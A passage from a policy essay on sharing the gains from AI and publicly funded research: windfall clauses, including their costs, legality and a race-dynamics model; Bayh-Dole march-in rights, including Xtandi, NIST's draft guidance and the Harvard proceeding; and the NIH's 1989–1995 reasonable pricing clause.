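Signing a windfall clause costs a company little, because it will probably never earn enough to owe anything. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting by 10% for each year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the cost of the promise in 2019 at $649 million. That is about 57% more than the largest corporate donor, the drug company Gilead, gave in cash in 2015. The usual discounting formula gives about $1.1 billion, which is still modest for a big technology company.

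In return, the company might get goodwill from customers, an advantage in hiring researchers who care about the effects of their work, and some protection from governments. Public anger at an enormous private fortune could lead to heavy taxes or nationalization, so a company that doesn't sign may still lose some of its profits. A loose precedent is Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made so much from uranium for the first atomic bombs that it feared nationalization. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

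The cost of the clause to a company has risen a great deal since 2019. A one in ten chance of earning $3 trillion a year, starting ten years from now, is worth about $1.27 trillion today at the same 10% discount rate, and the clause would take $157 billion of that. Anthropic's stock-market value of $1.5 trillion suggests that some investors have prospects of roughly this size in mind. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that "the clock is ticking", because a company that can clearly foresee a windfall has much less reason to sign.

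### Whether directors may promise it

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, and giving away hundreds of billions of dollars does not obviously qualify. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, and argue roughly as follows:

1. Directors may make reasonable gifts that they believe will benefit the company, for example by earning goodwill.
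2. Courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it, not by how it turned out.
3. When a company signs early, the expected cost is small and the benefits could be significant.
4. The directors may therefore sign, and the company must pay if the windfall comes.

*The Windfall Clause* compares such a clause to stock options. In 2005, Facebook had recently been worth $100 million, and it gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were worth far less when the board granted them.

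The argument is persuasive for 2019, though premise 3 gets weaker as the expected cost rises. Delaware courts use the tax code's limit on deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable, and there is little precedent for larger gifts. In the one Delaware case on the size of a gift, the court approved a donation to a museum without deciding whether it came to 7% of the company's income or as much as 17%. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company probably have more freedom because they are public benefit corporations. Shareholders would also generally have to sue within three years of the signing, and a later payment would not restart that period.

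### What a clause could do to a race

Companies competing to build transformative AI may skip precautions to get there sooner, and the temptation grows with the winner's share of the rewards. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a windfall clause to an existing mathematical model of such a race to study whether sharing the rewards would help.

Each company in the model has a capability, which measures how fast it could build the technology without precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and a loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (for "enmity") measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.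 If *e* is 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety just under 0.4, for an average payoff of almost 0.4. Losing would give it only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it would overtake. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, where overtaking is no longer worthwhile. The leader then wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

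Now suppose both have signed a clause, and the winner gives away a share *t* of the prize. Let *d* measure how bad the companies think it is for good causes to get the money, on the same scale as *e*. If there is no disaster, the payoffs are:

- for the winner, 1 − *td*
- for the loser, (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *d*)

The donated part of the prize is worth the same to each company whichever one wins, so winning matters less and the leader can be more careful. When *d* is 0.3, a clause that gives away 68% of the prize removes the risk and leaves both companies better off.

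| | No clause | 68% of the prize given away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 100% |
| Leader's average payoff | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Runner-up's average payoff | 0.20 | 0.64 |

The 2020 schedule would help much less. A firm with a $3 trillion profit would give away 12.4% of it, which in the same race would raise the chance of avoiding disaster only from 40% to 44%.

Companies may also sign before they know who is ahead. The standard case in Bova and colleagues' model has two companies, with *e* at 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. Without a clause, their formulas give a 23% risk of disaster and an average payoff of 0.58. If the winner had to give everything away, nobody would gain by cutting corners, there would be no disaster and each company would get 1 − *d*. Signing is therefore worthwhile if *d* is below 0.42. With five companies, the risk is 45% and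 the average payoff is 0.33, so signing is worthwhile for any *d* up to 0.67. More dangerous races give companies more reason to sign, even those that would rather see a rival win than the money go to charity.

These results depend on every competitor signing, and Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only when all of them have. That would be hard to arrange among American and Chinese companies. They also conclude that companies would rarely want to leave after learning who was ahead, which seems too optimistic. A company whose lead is at least *e* can be perfectly safe and still win, so the clause only costs it money. In their standard case, the leader is in this position in 56% of races. In the model, companies have good reasons to sign early, but the one that ends up owing the money would often want to leave.

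### Making a very large company pay

A company that owed $371 billion a year could spend $10 billion a year looking for a loophole and still come out far ahead if it found one. The clause's drafters would have to work years earlier, on a tiny fraction of that budget. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that such a company might outspend its opponents and bribe or threaten officials. They suggest that it should pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor any AI that would help the company in court. The AI proposal is ingenious, but it depends on the company handing over its best tools in the middle of a dispute.

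It is easier to stop a company from moving its profits elsewhere. The clause can count the profits of the whole corporate group, so transferring them to a subsidiary doesn't reduce what the company owes. The company also cannot lawfully pay out all its money as dividends, because it must allow for what it owes before it pays shareholders. If it sells its technology to a company that has not signed, the sale price counts as profit, but this protects the distributor only if the price is enormous. A company that sold its technology early for $1 trillion would owe less than $9 billion, and the buyer would owe nothing even if it went on to earn $3 trillion a year.

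A bigger gap is that a company can have large revenue but no profit. AI companies spend heavily on computing power, as Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon show. A company that spent all its income this way would owe nothing, while its suppliers grew rich. A clause based on stock-market value would be harder to avoid, but a company could then owe money without having made a profit.

Since the schedule applies to profit before tax, a company in the 50% band that also paid a tax of more than 50% on the same profit could lose money on every extra dollar it earned. A simple remedy is to apply the schedule to profit after tax. O'Keefe and colleagues also favour letting a well-designed tax replace the clause. They think taxation has advantages, including democratic legitimacy, but that a global tax on AI profits is not politically feasible for now.

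### Who would spend the money

The simplest plan is an equal payment to everyone alive. If the company in the earlier example gave $371 billion a year to about 8.2 billion people, each would get about $45 a year. That would help someone in extreme poverty a little, but it would not replace a lost wage. O'Keefe and colleagues also describe a fund run by experts, who would look for projects that do the most good per dollar, and a fund that would apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. In the expert-run fund, an outside party would have a contractual right to sue managers who strayed from the purpose, so enforcement would not depend on attorneys general alone.

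Larks, a pseudonymous forum writer, argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) that the chief executive would end up controlling the money a windfall clause gives away. In an ordinary company, Larks says, shareholders receive most of the profits, and many of them are ordinary people with pensions. A chief executive who owns 10% of the company can spend only 10% of what it pays out. Under a clause that gives away half, the same person would have 5% to spend privately and might direct the other 50%. They could not spend that half on personal luxuries, but they could fund political and social causes, which is what many very rich people want money for.

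This would also undermine the safety argument. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and the losers value the donations equally. If the winner chooses the causes, it may value the donated money as much as its own profit, while its rivals may hate the causes it funds. Winning would then matter at least as much as it would without the clause.

The 2020 designs give the money to an independent body, but Larks knew of no company that had signed a windfall clause and set up a binding trust to receive the money, and expected managers to have a lot of influence over any trust they did create. Larks thought board supervision would stop the worst abuses but not much else. Delaware's courts have let managers direct company gifts to their favourite charities, which gives some support to this worry. Larks' remedy was to fix the recipients in advance, for example by paying cash to everyone equally,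 and ideally to have every company choose the same ones. That answers most of the objection, and it suggests that a clause that leaves the choice of recipients until later is not worth much.

### Who has adopted anything like it

No leading AI company was publicly known to have signed a windfall clause by early December 2026. The nearest thing is the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, which also pays out only after extraordinary success. But the warrant was part of the compensation for giving up the cap, and it benefits one charity with close ties to the company. Before its 2004 stock-market listing, Google made a simpler promise to devote about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and it followed through the next year.

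Anthropic has discussed sharing the gains mainly as a job for governments. In June 2026 it proposed measures for different levels of job loss. Fortune (2026) reported that, for an "unprecedented" level, it listed basic income, sovereign wealth models (publicly owned investment funds) and ways of sharing equity. Anthropic did not promise any of its own profits for these measures.

The Future of Life Institute researched a Windfall Trust that would receive windfall money and pay out income from its investments, first to the most economically vulnerable and eventually to everyone in the world as an income floor. In late 2024 the institute began turning the project into a separate organization.

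The resulting Windfall Trust, founded and led by Adrian Brown, is mainly a policy group. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects. Its Policy Atlas collects ideas such as worker retraining and universal basic capital, according to IFOW's *Windfall Policy Atlas*. The older ambition continues in its research, where Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend in case AI breaks the link between work and income. The emphasis on policy is sensible because a trust needs a company or government willing to fund it.

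### Pledges by founders and staff

All seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, a pledge Dario Amodei included in a January 2026 essay (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*). At the time, Fortune (2026) put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, an estimate from when Anthropic was worth $183 billion. On those figures, the pledge came to nearly $21 billion, or 11% of the company. New share issues have reduced the founders' stakes, but the company's value has risen about eightfold, so the pledge is probably worth more than $100 billion.

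That is close to the 12.4% that the 2020 schedule would take from a $3 trillion profit, and the founders' pledge doesn't depend on a windfall. But it covers only their own shares, not the much larger part of Anthropic that belongs to Amazon, Google and other investors. The founders can also choose the causes, so part of Larks' objection applies to them.

The founders' pledge would be hard to enforce. American courts enforce some promises to charities even when the charity gave nothing in return, but in California and New York someone must also have acted in reliance on the promise. Public accounts of the pledge mention no contract or named charity. Altman has signed the Giving Pledge, which asks billionaires to donate more than half of their wealth but is openly non-binding.

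Anthropic's staff have pledged shares that could be worth billions of dollars, and the company has said it will match them, which makes this partly a commitment by Anthropic itself. Once an employee moves shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity runs for a donor, the charity owns them and the donor can only recommend where the money goes. An employee who still holds the shares can usually withdraw the pledge, unless they have signed an agreement.

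The founders could bind themselves in the same way by giving shares to charities now. They could also sign a contract like the one offered by the charity Founders Pledge, which commits entrepreneurs to donate part of what they make from selling their companies. They could do either without giving up the special share that gives them control of Anthropic.

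## March-in rights

Universities and companies that accept research money from the US government must also accept march-in rights under the Bayh-Dole Act, whereas a windfall clause is voluntary. If the owner of a federally funded invention fails to put it to proper use, the government can require the owner to license it to someone else. No agency has used this power since Congress created it in 1980, according to *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

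### The bargain

Before 1980 the government usually kept the patents on inventions it had paid for, and it held about 28,000 of them, according to Mondaq. CSIS's *Universities, Patents, and the Future of U.S. Competitiveness* recounts that few federally funded university inventions left the laboratory in those years. A new drug needs years of expensive testing, and a company without exclusive rights could pay for the tests and then watch a rival sell the same drug. Elmer Staats, who then headed the GAO, found that manufacturers had left hundreds of promising compounds from NIH-funded research untested for this reason. A former aide to Senator Birch Bayh, who co-sponsored the Bayh-Dole Act, describes those findings in IPWatchdog's *Analysis of March-In Rights Guidance Marks a Sad Day for the GAO*.

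Under the Act, a university or company can keep the patent on what it invents with federal money, and can sell exclusive licences. In return, it must tell the funding agency about an invention within two months after the inventor reports it, decide within two years whether to keep the patent rights, and apply for a patent within a year of that decision. The government gets a free licence to use the invention itself. A company with the exclusive right to sell the invention in the United States must generally make its products there too.

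Congress dropped a rule from the 1980 bill that would have made recipients repay some of the money. The public's return under the Act therefore depends on people being able to use the inventions, and march-in rights are the main protection if they cannot.

### How an agency would march in

The agency must first show that the Act covers the invention. The Act applies if someone conceived the invention, or first made it work, while doing research under a federal funding agreement. If a professor has an idea at home and builds the first working version with an NIH grant, the Act covers the invention. If the professor had built a working version before the grant began, the Act would not cover it, though it would cover any new invention made during the grant.

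Patent records don't always show whether the government has march-in rights. A patent must disclose federal support, but the GAO found that some owners leave this out or name the wrong agreement. Grants made mainly for education don't give the government these rights. The Bayh-Dole Act may also not apply to other transaction agreements, flexible contracts that let agencies avoid many of the usual procurement rules.

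Only the agency that funded the research can march in. It can act on its own initiative or after a petition, which anyone may send. The Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024) describes the procedure. The agency notifies the owner and may hold informal talks. If it goes ahead, it gives written notice of its reasons and, where necessary, takes evidence in a hearing closed to the public. It must then establish at least one of the four grounds in the U.S. Code's *March-in rights* section:

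1. The owner has not taken effective steps toward "practical application" of the invention, and is not expected to within a reasonable time.
2. The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
3. They are not reasonably meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations.
4. A company with exclusive US rights has broken its agreement to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained such an agreement or a waiver.

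The agency can then require the owner, or a company that holds an exclusive licence, to license the invention to a "responsible applicant". The new licence may be exclusive or non-exclusive, and its terms must be reasonable in the circumstances, which would normally mean that the applicant pays a royalty. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. The owner keeps the patent. March-in could help buyers if competition lowers the product's price, but the government collects nothing, so taxpayers get no share of the profits.

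The owner can appeal within the agency and has 60 days to petition the US Court of Federal Claims. If the agency relied on the first or third ground, its order has no effect until the appeals are over. An order on health or manufacturing grounds can take effect at once. This difference matters a great deal for a drug with only a few years of patent protection left.

### Whether "reasonable terms" include the price

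Most petitioners have complained about high prices, which are not one of the four grounds. They rely instead on the Act's definition of practical application, which requires that an invention's benefits be "available to the public on reasonable terms". Their argument runs:

1. An owner achieves practical application only by making the invention's benefits available to the public on reasonable terms.
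2. The price is the most important term of any sale.
3. An owner who allows an unreasonable price has not achieved practical application, so the agency may march in.

Opponents reply that an owner meets the requirement once the product is on the market. They argue that Congress wanted inventions to reach the public and would have said so plainly if it had also wanted agencies to regulate prices. Bayh's former aide takes the phrase to describe the terms on which universities license inventions to companies, and says that nobody proposed the price reading until about 20 years after the Act passed. In Senate testimony, the patent scholar Adam Mossoff (2024) argued that the text of the Act and its past interpretation by courts and agencies both rule out price controls. Other patent scholars and former judges wrote in ICLE's *Comments of Patent-Law Experts in NIST ROI on Exercise of March-In Rights*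 that basing march-in on price would contradict the Act's text and purpose.

The price reading fits the words better, because the definition concerns terms offered to the public, and members of the public buy drugs, not patent licences. But the opponents have a good point about purpose, since the first ground is mainly aimed at owners who leave an invention unused, and the Act contains no method for deciding which prices are reasonable. No court has chosen between the two readings, because no agency has made a march-in decision that an owner could appeal. Congress could settle the matter by amending the Act but has not.

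### Xtandi

Agencies have received about a dozen petitions and refused them all. Most were requests to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, to lower the price of drugs or other medical technology. The NIH has consistently answered that a high price is not enough reason to march in if patients can get the product.

The longest fight was over Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient as much as $178,000 a year. Research at the University of California, funded by HHS and the Defense Department, produced three patents on it. Petitioners argued several times between 2016 and 2021 that the American price was not a reasonable term. One supporter of march-in told the GAO that the drug cost some US patients about $190,000 in 2022, compared with $30,000 to $57,000 in other rich countries.

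Both departments refused. HHS wrote in its March 2023 letter that the drug was widely available and that marching in would not be an effective way to lower its price, because the proceedings would be long and the patents had limited time left.

HHS's argument about time is somewhat self-serving, because an agency that answers slowly enough can reject any petition on the same grounds. HHS took more than a year to answer the 2021 petition. The three patents were due to expire between May 2026 and August 2027, so at least three years remained when HHS refused, and about ten had remained when the first petition arrived. But HHS was probably right that the owner could have delayed the process further, because an order based on practical application would have had to wait for the appeals.

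### The 2023 draft guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes the Act's regulations, proposed a rule in January 2021 barring agencies from marching in solely because of a company's pricing decisions. It received more than 81,000 comments, many of them hostile, and left that provision out of the final rule in 2023. In December 2023 it published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price under the first two grounds, practical application and health or safety. The GAO points out that the 2021 proposal and the draft guidance are compatible, since price can be a factor without being sufficient by itself.

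The draft would not have bound anyone, and it did not explain how to recognize an unreasonable price. The head of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that had petitioned the NIH, criticized it for not using prices in other countries as a standard. Only two of the draft's eight hypothetical scenarios discussed price, and those concerned water purification and respiratory masks in an emergency. None of the three scenarios about drugs mentioned price. Bayh's former aide suspects that officials wrote the scenarios this way as a quiet protest, after political appointees reportedly ordered them to include price. The GAO did not report such an order, but it found that some officials at the agencies involved disagreed with including price.

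NIST received 51,762 comments that took a side, and about 91% supported the draft. Nearly all of them were copies of nine form letters.

| | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of form letters | 46,681 | 4,059 |
| Individually written | 656 | 366 |
| Total | 47,337 | 4,425 |

Bayh's former aide accuses the GAO of burying the number of form letters in favour, and those letters are a good reason not to read 91% as a measure of public opinion. But 92% of the opposing comments were form letters too. Of the individually written comments, 64% were in favour, though all 52 universities that commented were against. Many of the universities feared that companies would stop licensing federally funded inventions if the government might later object to the price.

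NIST revised the draft in 2024 but never finished it. Its officials told the GAO that there was too little agreement among agencies and outside groups, and that they had to reconsider after the administration changed in January 2025. As of December 2025 they had no timetable. AIP reported that the Trump administration had not withdrawn the draft, though industry supporters of the Act had asked the president to do so. *US GAO march-in rule analysis angers both sides of debate* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the GAO annoyed both sides when it published its review without deciding whether the law allows agencies to consider price.

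### How few drugs the power could reach

Even an agency determined to lower drug prices could do little with march-in rights. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a Stanford patent scholar, and Bhaven Sampat studied the 883 new drugs that US regulators approved from 1985 to 2022. Only 68 (8%) had at least one patent that disclosed federal funding, and for 18 (2%), every patent did.

The smaller number matters more, because a rival needs permission to use every patent on a drug. If the government licenses two patents and the manufacturer privately owns a third, the rival still cannot sell a copy. HHS researchers found the same problem among drugs with patents still in force, where 50 of the 63 products with some federally funded patent protection also had other patents. The GAO's figures cover only conventional chemical drugs, and the true number is probably somewhat higher because some owners fail to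 disclose federal funding.

Cleary's group found that public money helped to produce almost every new drug. The government has march-in rights over very few of these drugs because most of the money paid for basic research, which often produces no patent. Companies then patent the drugs they develop from that research.

### Whether an unused power still works as a threat

Supporters of march-in answer that the power can be useful even when agencies don't use it. A company may develop an invention sooner or keep its price down if it knows the government could license the invention to rivals. Several people told the GAO that the authority was valuable as leverage to get inventions to market, and officials at the Defense Department, NASA and the NIH had earlier told it much the same.

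The evidence that the threat works consists mostly of such statements. The GAO concluded that it could discuss only hypothetical effects, since nobody has ever marched in. To show that it works, a researcher would need cases in which an owner changed its behaviour because it feared losing exclusivity, and preferably a comparison with similar inventions that had no federal funding.

University licences usually set deadlines for developing and selling an invention, and a university can end the licence if a company misses them. The Bayh-Dole Act may have encouraged such terms, but a university that earns royalties has its own reasons to want them. One university official told the GAO that the university rarely has to remind companies of their deadlines.

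The best-known case about price counts against the leverage argument. In December 2003 the drug company Abbott roughly quintupled the price of Norvir, an HIV drug it had developed partly with federal money. An advocacy group petitioned the NIH to march in, and the NIH refused in 2004. Abbott exempted some government programmes from the increase, perhaps because of public pressure, but kept it for private buyers.

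The threat of a march-in must be credible to deter a price increase. Suppose a company can make an extra $200 million by raising its price, but would lose $1 billion if the government licensed a competitor. The threat will stop the company only if it thinks the chance of a march-in is above 20%. After a dozen refusals to march in, few companies would think the chance was that high in a dispute about price.

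Opponents say that even a small risk of price-based march-in would frighten investors away from federally funded inventions, but they have no case to point to either. Both sides assume that the threat of march-in changes behavior. If a small risk would deter investors, it should also give companies some reason to restrain their prices.

### The proceeding against Harvard

The closest any agency has come to marching in was during a wider fight between the Trump administration and Harvard University, and it had little to do with prices. On August 8, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president announcing a review of all the university's federally funded research and the start of a march-in process. He accused Harvard of failing "to live up to its obligations to the American taxpayer", according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025).

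According to the law firm WSGR, the letter alleged that Harvard had failed to disclose and claim inventions on time, to make sure that exclusive licensees manufactured in the United States, and to achieve practical application of the inventions. Lutnick demanded a list of every patent that came from federal grants, with proof of compliance, by September 5.

The letter combined two powers. If a university misses the deadlines for disclosing or claiming an invention, the funding agency can take ownership of it. March-in leaves the university as the owner and adds another licensee. Losing ownership is the harsher penalty, but it could also be easier to justify, because a missed deadline is easier to prove than an unmet health need. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* also raises a possible conflict with the Constitution's Takings Clause, which bars the government from taking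 private property without fair payment.

Lutnick also faced a problem that drew less attention. The power to march in belongs to the agency that funded the research, and most of Harvard's federal research money comes from the NIH. Under the Act's wording, Commerce could not march in on a drug patent that resulted from an NIH grant, so HHS would have to do it.

Ouellette told Higher Ed Dive that Commerce had stated no legal theory and that the motive seemed political. She said it was unclear whether the move would hurt Harvard much, because many universities make no money from their patents. Justin Mendoza, of a student group that supports marching in to lower drug prices, thought the move looked like an abuse of the Act because the letter named no specific invention. Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* notes that universities already report through a federal database much of the information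 Lutnick wanted, and raises the possibility that the letter was more symbolic than substantive.

Harvard disputed the allegations. In March 2026, Commerce was still considering a first use of march-in rights, Robertson reported. By early December, there was no public sign that Commerce had licensed or taken any Harvard patent. Lutnick has also proposed that the government take half of universities' patent royalties, which would raise money without the government having to show that a university had broken a rule.

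The letter may have made the threat of march-in more credible, but mostly for institutions that displease the administration. A company deciding whether to license a Harvard patent now has to consider the university's politics as well as its own conduct. This weakens the Act's basic bargain and has not benefited patients.

### What march-in could reach in an AI company

Federal money has supported some patented AI methods. The GAO counted 129,643 US patents that disclosed federal support, with applications filed between 2000 and 2024. About one in ten, or 13,720, involved computer technology. If an AI company held exclusive rights to one of these, the funding agency could in principle license it to a competitor.

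But a licence to use one method would not let the competitor build a leading model. Most of an AI company's value lies in things that march-in does not cover:

- Model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Companies protect their best ones by keeping them secret, and a patent licence includes no copy of them.
- Trade secrets, such as how a company selects its training data. A company that patents a method has to publish it, so many prefer to say nothing.
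- Computing power. A competitor with a free licence would still need machines comparable to those that Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon.
- Staff, who can leave for a competitor but whom no agency can license.

Drugs differ from AI products because a patent on the molecule may be the main barrier to competitors, who can make the same pill once they have a licence. Even so, only 2% of drugs depended wholly on federally funded patents, and the share of AI products that do is probably smaller.

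March-in rights help when one company has exclusive control of an invention the public funded, which is not what taxpayers who helped pay for AI are complaining about. Much of the public money for neural networks paid for published research that anyone could use, so it left no exclusive right for the government to override. Google patented the transformer, but it paid for that research itself, so march-in rights don't cover the patent.

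Even future research contracts might not give the government march-in rights. In June 2025 the Defense Department signed an "other transaction" agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes. If the Bayh-Dole Act does not apply to such an agreement, the government has no march-in rights over the resulting inventions unless the agreement grants them.

### Rights in data and software

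Federal contracts have separate rules for data and software, and these look more promising for AI because they do not depend on patents. Under the Defense Department's long-standing rules, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid for development.

| Who paid to develop the software | What the Defense Department may do with it |
|---|---|
| The government alone | Use it, copy it and give it to anyone for any purpose |
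| The government and the company | Use and share it for government purposes, usually for five years, and without limits after that |
| The company alone | Use it under tight restrictions |
| The company alone, if it sells the software commercially | Whatever the ordinary commercial licence allows |

Civilian agencies generally get unlimited rights to data and software that a contractor first produces under the contract. Under grants, the government normally gets a free right to use the resulting work for federal purposes.

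An agency that paid for all of a model's training might be able to give the weights to other companies. The rules were written long before weights were valuable, so a court might have to decide whether weights count as software, data or neither. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their leading models with private money and sell access to them commercially, so the government is in the last row of the table, along with every other customer.

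The Trump administration has proposed going further for the government's own use. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, a contract clause proposed by the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, would require AI companies to grant the government an irrevocable licence to their systems for "any lawful" use. This would strengthen the government's position as a customer, but it would not let a competitor use the model or lower the price for the public.

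No prominent proposal from 2025 or 2026 would extend march-in itself to AI. AI has mostly been raised as an argument against expanding march-in. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, objected to the 2023 draft guidance partly because the government was also funding chip and AI research, and price-based march-in could discourage companies from taking part. That might be true of a startup that needs a university's chip patents, but companies that raise tens of billions of dollars privately could do without the grant.

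To work for AI, march-in rights would have to apply to the model, and Congress could make this a condition of future public money or of time on publicly funded computers. One form would require the company to hand its weights to a competitor. That is riskier than licensing a drug, where the competitor makes a product that regulators have already judged safe. A model that can help people build weapons or break into computer systems becomes harder to control with each company that holds a copy, and an agency that regretted its decision could end the licence but might not recover every copy. The other form would let the company keep its weights but require it to sell access on reasonable terms. The agency would then need to define a reasonable price, which NIST did not manage to do for drugs in its draft.

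## Price conditions on drugs developed with the NIH

The NIH faced the problem of defining a reasonable price three decades before NIST did. From 1989 to 1995, its agreements with companies included a reasonable pricing clause, which tied a drug's price to the public investment in it. Companies had to accept the clause before starting work, whereas march-in applies to inventions that already have an owner. Both sides in the argument over drug prices still cite the episode, because the NIH introduced the clause and then withdrew it, so the number of agreements companies signed with and without it can be compared.

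### What the companies agreed to

Most NIH money goes to scientists at universities and hospitals, whose inventions fall under the Bayh-Dole Act. About 15% of the NIH's 1993 budget paid for its own laboratories. A 1986 law allowed federal laboratories to sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with companies. Both sides could contribute staff, equipment and materials, but only the company could contribute money. In return, the company could negotiate for an exclusive licence to whatever the government's scientists invented during the project, without competing against other bidders.

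Many of the NIH's projects with companies were small. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Technology Transfer and the Public Interest* (1993) covers 61 agreements that three NIH institutes made between 1990 and 1992. Half of the companies promised $40,000 or less, and a third promised no money.

The pricing clause came out of a dispute over AZT, the first drug to slow HIV. Burroughs Wellcome launched it in 1987 at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year, although scientists at the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, had helped to develop it. Congress and the public were outraged, and in 1989 the Public Health Service, the NIH's parent organization, adopted the clause. It would not have applied to AZT, because Burroughs Wellcome had neither a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) nor an exclusive government licence for the drug.

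The model agreement stated a concern that there be a "reasonable relationship" between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health and safety needs. A company with an exclusive licence might have to provide confidential evidence of that relationship. But the model licence protected the company's right to a reasonable profit and denied the government any power to "set or dictate prices".

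The clause contained no formula for setting a price. If taxpayers spent $20 million on a drug and its maker spent $180 million, the clause did not settle whether the maker should take a tenth off the price, give up $20 million in revenue or charge no more than its rivals. The model terms also set no penalty for a company that charged too much.

### Two drugs that reached the market

Bristol-Myers Squibb sold the two drugs that tested the clause. The NIH had discovered ddI, another HIV drug, and licensed it to the company in 1988. James Love, who heads Knowledge Ecology International and has long defended price conditions, writes in *KEI Comments on NIH Proposal* (2024) that the government could license competitors if the company failed to justify its price. The company launched ddI in 1991 at roughly 30% below AZT's price, according to Love's *The NIH does not enforce the statutory requirement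 to restrict the scope* (2023). In 1993 one of its vice presidents told Congress that the company had honoured its pricing obligations. The clause may have contributed to the discount, but the second drug in a class often has to undercut the first anyway.

The public did worse with Taxol, a cancer drug. It had no patent, and the government had taken it through the final stage of clinical trials. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, Bristol-Myers Squibb received exclusive use of the trial data that regulators needed, which amounted to a monopoly of about five years. The National Cancer Institute then gave the company a list of 15 drugs and asked it to price Taxol no higher than their median. The company chose a price just below that, $4.87 a milligram. The government had been paying a contractor $0.25 a milligram to make the drug for trials.

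Some gap between those figures was reasonable, because a seller has costs beyond manufacturing. But the median of other drugs' prices depends on what their makers can charge, and does not reflect the public investment in Taxol, which was the reason for having a clause. Genentech also complained that the list included its human growth hormone, which does not treat cancer, at a price far above the company's own estimate.

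### The hearings and the repeal

Congress held three hearings on these prices in early 1993, and the NIH held two of its own the next year. Executives from Pfizer, Bristol-Myers Squibb and Eli Lilly sat on the July panel. After complaints about industry's influence, the September panel included more consumer and patient groups. According to the NIH (1994) report on the meetings, about ten companies had said they would not sign agreements containing the clause.

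A case study with fictitious names, which the NIH prepared for the July meeting, shows why a company might reject the clause. The company owns a promising painkiller, and NIH scientists want to test it. If they find a new use for it, a lower price for that use will also lower the price for every use the company has already patented. The company could pay a university or a commercial laboratory to run the trials instead, so it rejects the clause.

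Companies also disliked not knowing how or when the government might object to a price. Some negotiated changes, and the inspector general found altered clauses in 2 of the 16 agreements made in 1990, 4 of the 21 made in 1991 and 7 of the 24 made in 1992. One alteration let the company decline to provide evidence, in which case the NIH could license the invention to others.

The September panel heard that the number of agreements had not fallen. BioWorld reported that Barbara McGarey, an NIH technology transfer official, gave the same account but warned that lost opportunities would not appear in the figures. One scientist testified that a company had refused to supply a compound for epilepsy research, though the panel was unsure whether the clause was the reason. It concluded that there was "as yet no proof" of harm, but that the perception of harm was itself a problem.

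Most of the panel wanted to keep the clause but amend it. Members favoured a clearer definition, exemptions for some kinds of research, or a plan from each company for getting its drug to patients who could not afford it. James Barrett, who ran a small company called Genetic Therapy, suggested that the condition should depend on how much risk the company took. He argued that AZT and Taxol had offended people because the companies invested after the NIH had paid to remove most of the risk, and that early research should be exempt. His reasoning is close to Mazzucato's argument from risk.

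Harold Varmus, the NIH's director, abolished the clause on April 11, 1995. The NIH said it had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without benefiting the public. It also said that it had neither the expertise nor a legal mandate to judge prices, and that some companies had become reluctant even to share materials with its scientists. The NIH had never enforced the clause, so companies were reacting to the possibility that it would.

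### Counting the agreements

In 2021 the NIH published an analysis that appeared to vindicate Varmus. The NIH counted 162 CRADAs in fiscal years 1991 to 1995, before the repeal took effect, and 711 in 1996 to 2000. The number of companies involved rose from 104 to 246. Opponents of price conditions have used similar figures. The technology policy think tank ITIF, in its *Comments Before the US Senate Help Committee* (2023), cited an immediate rebound in 1996 as evidence against a new pricing requirement proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Reasonable Pricing Clauses* (2023), lawmakers dropped the proposal after drug companies and others warned that it would discourage innovation.

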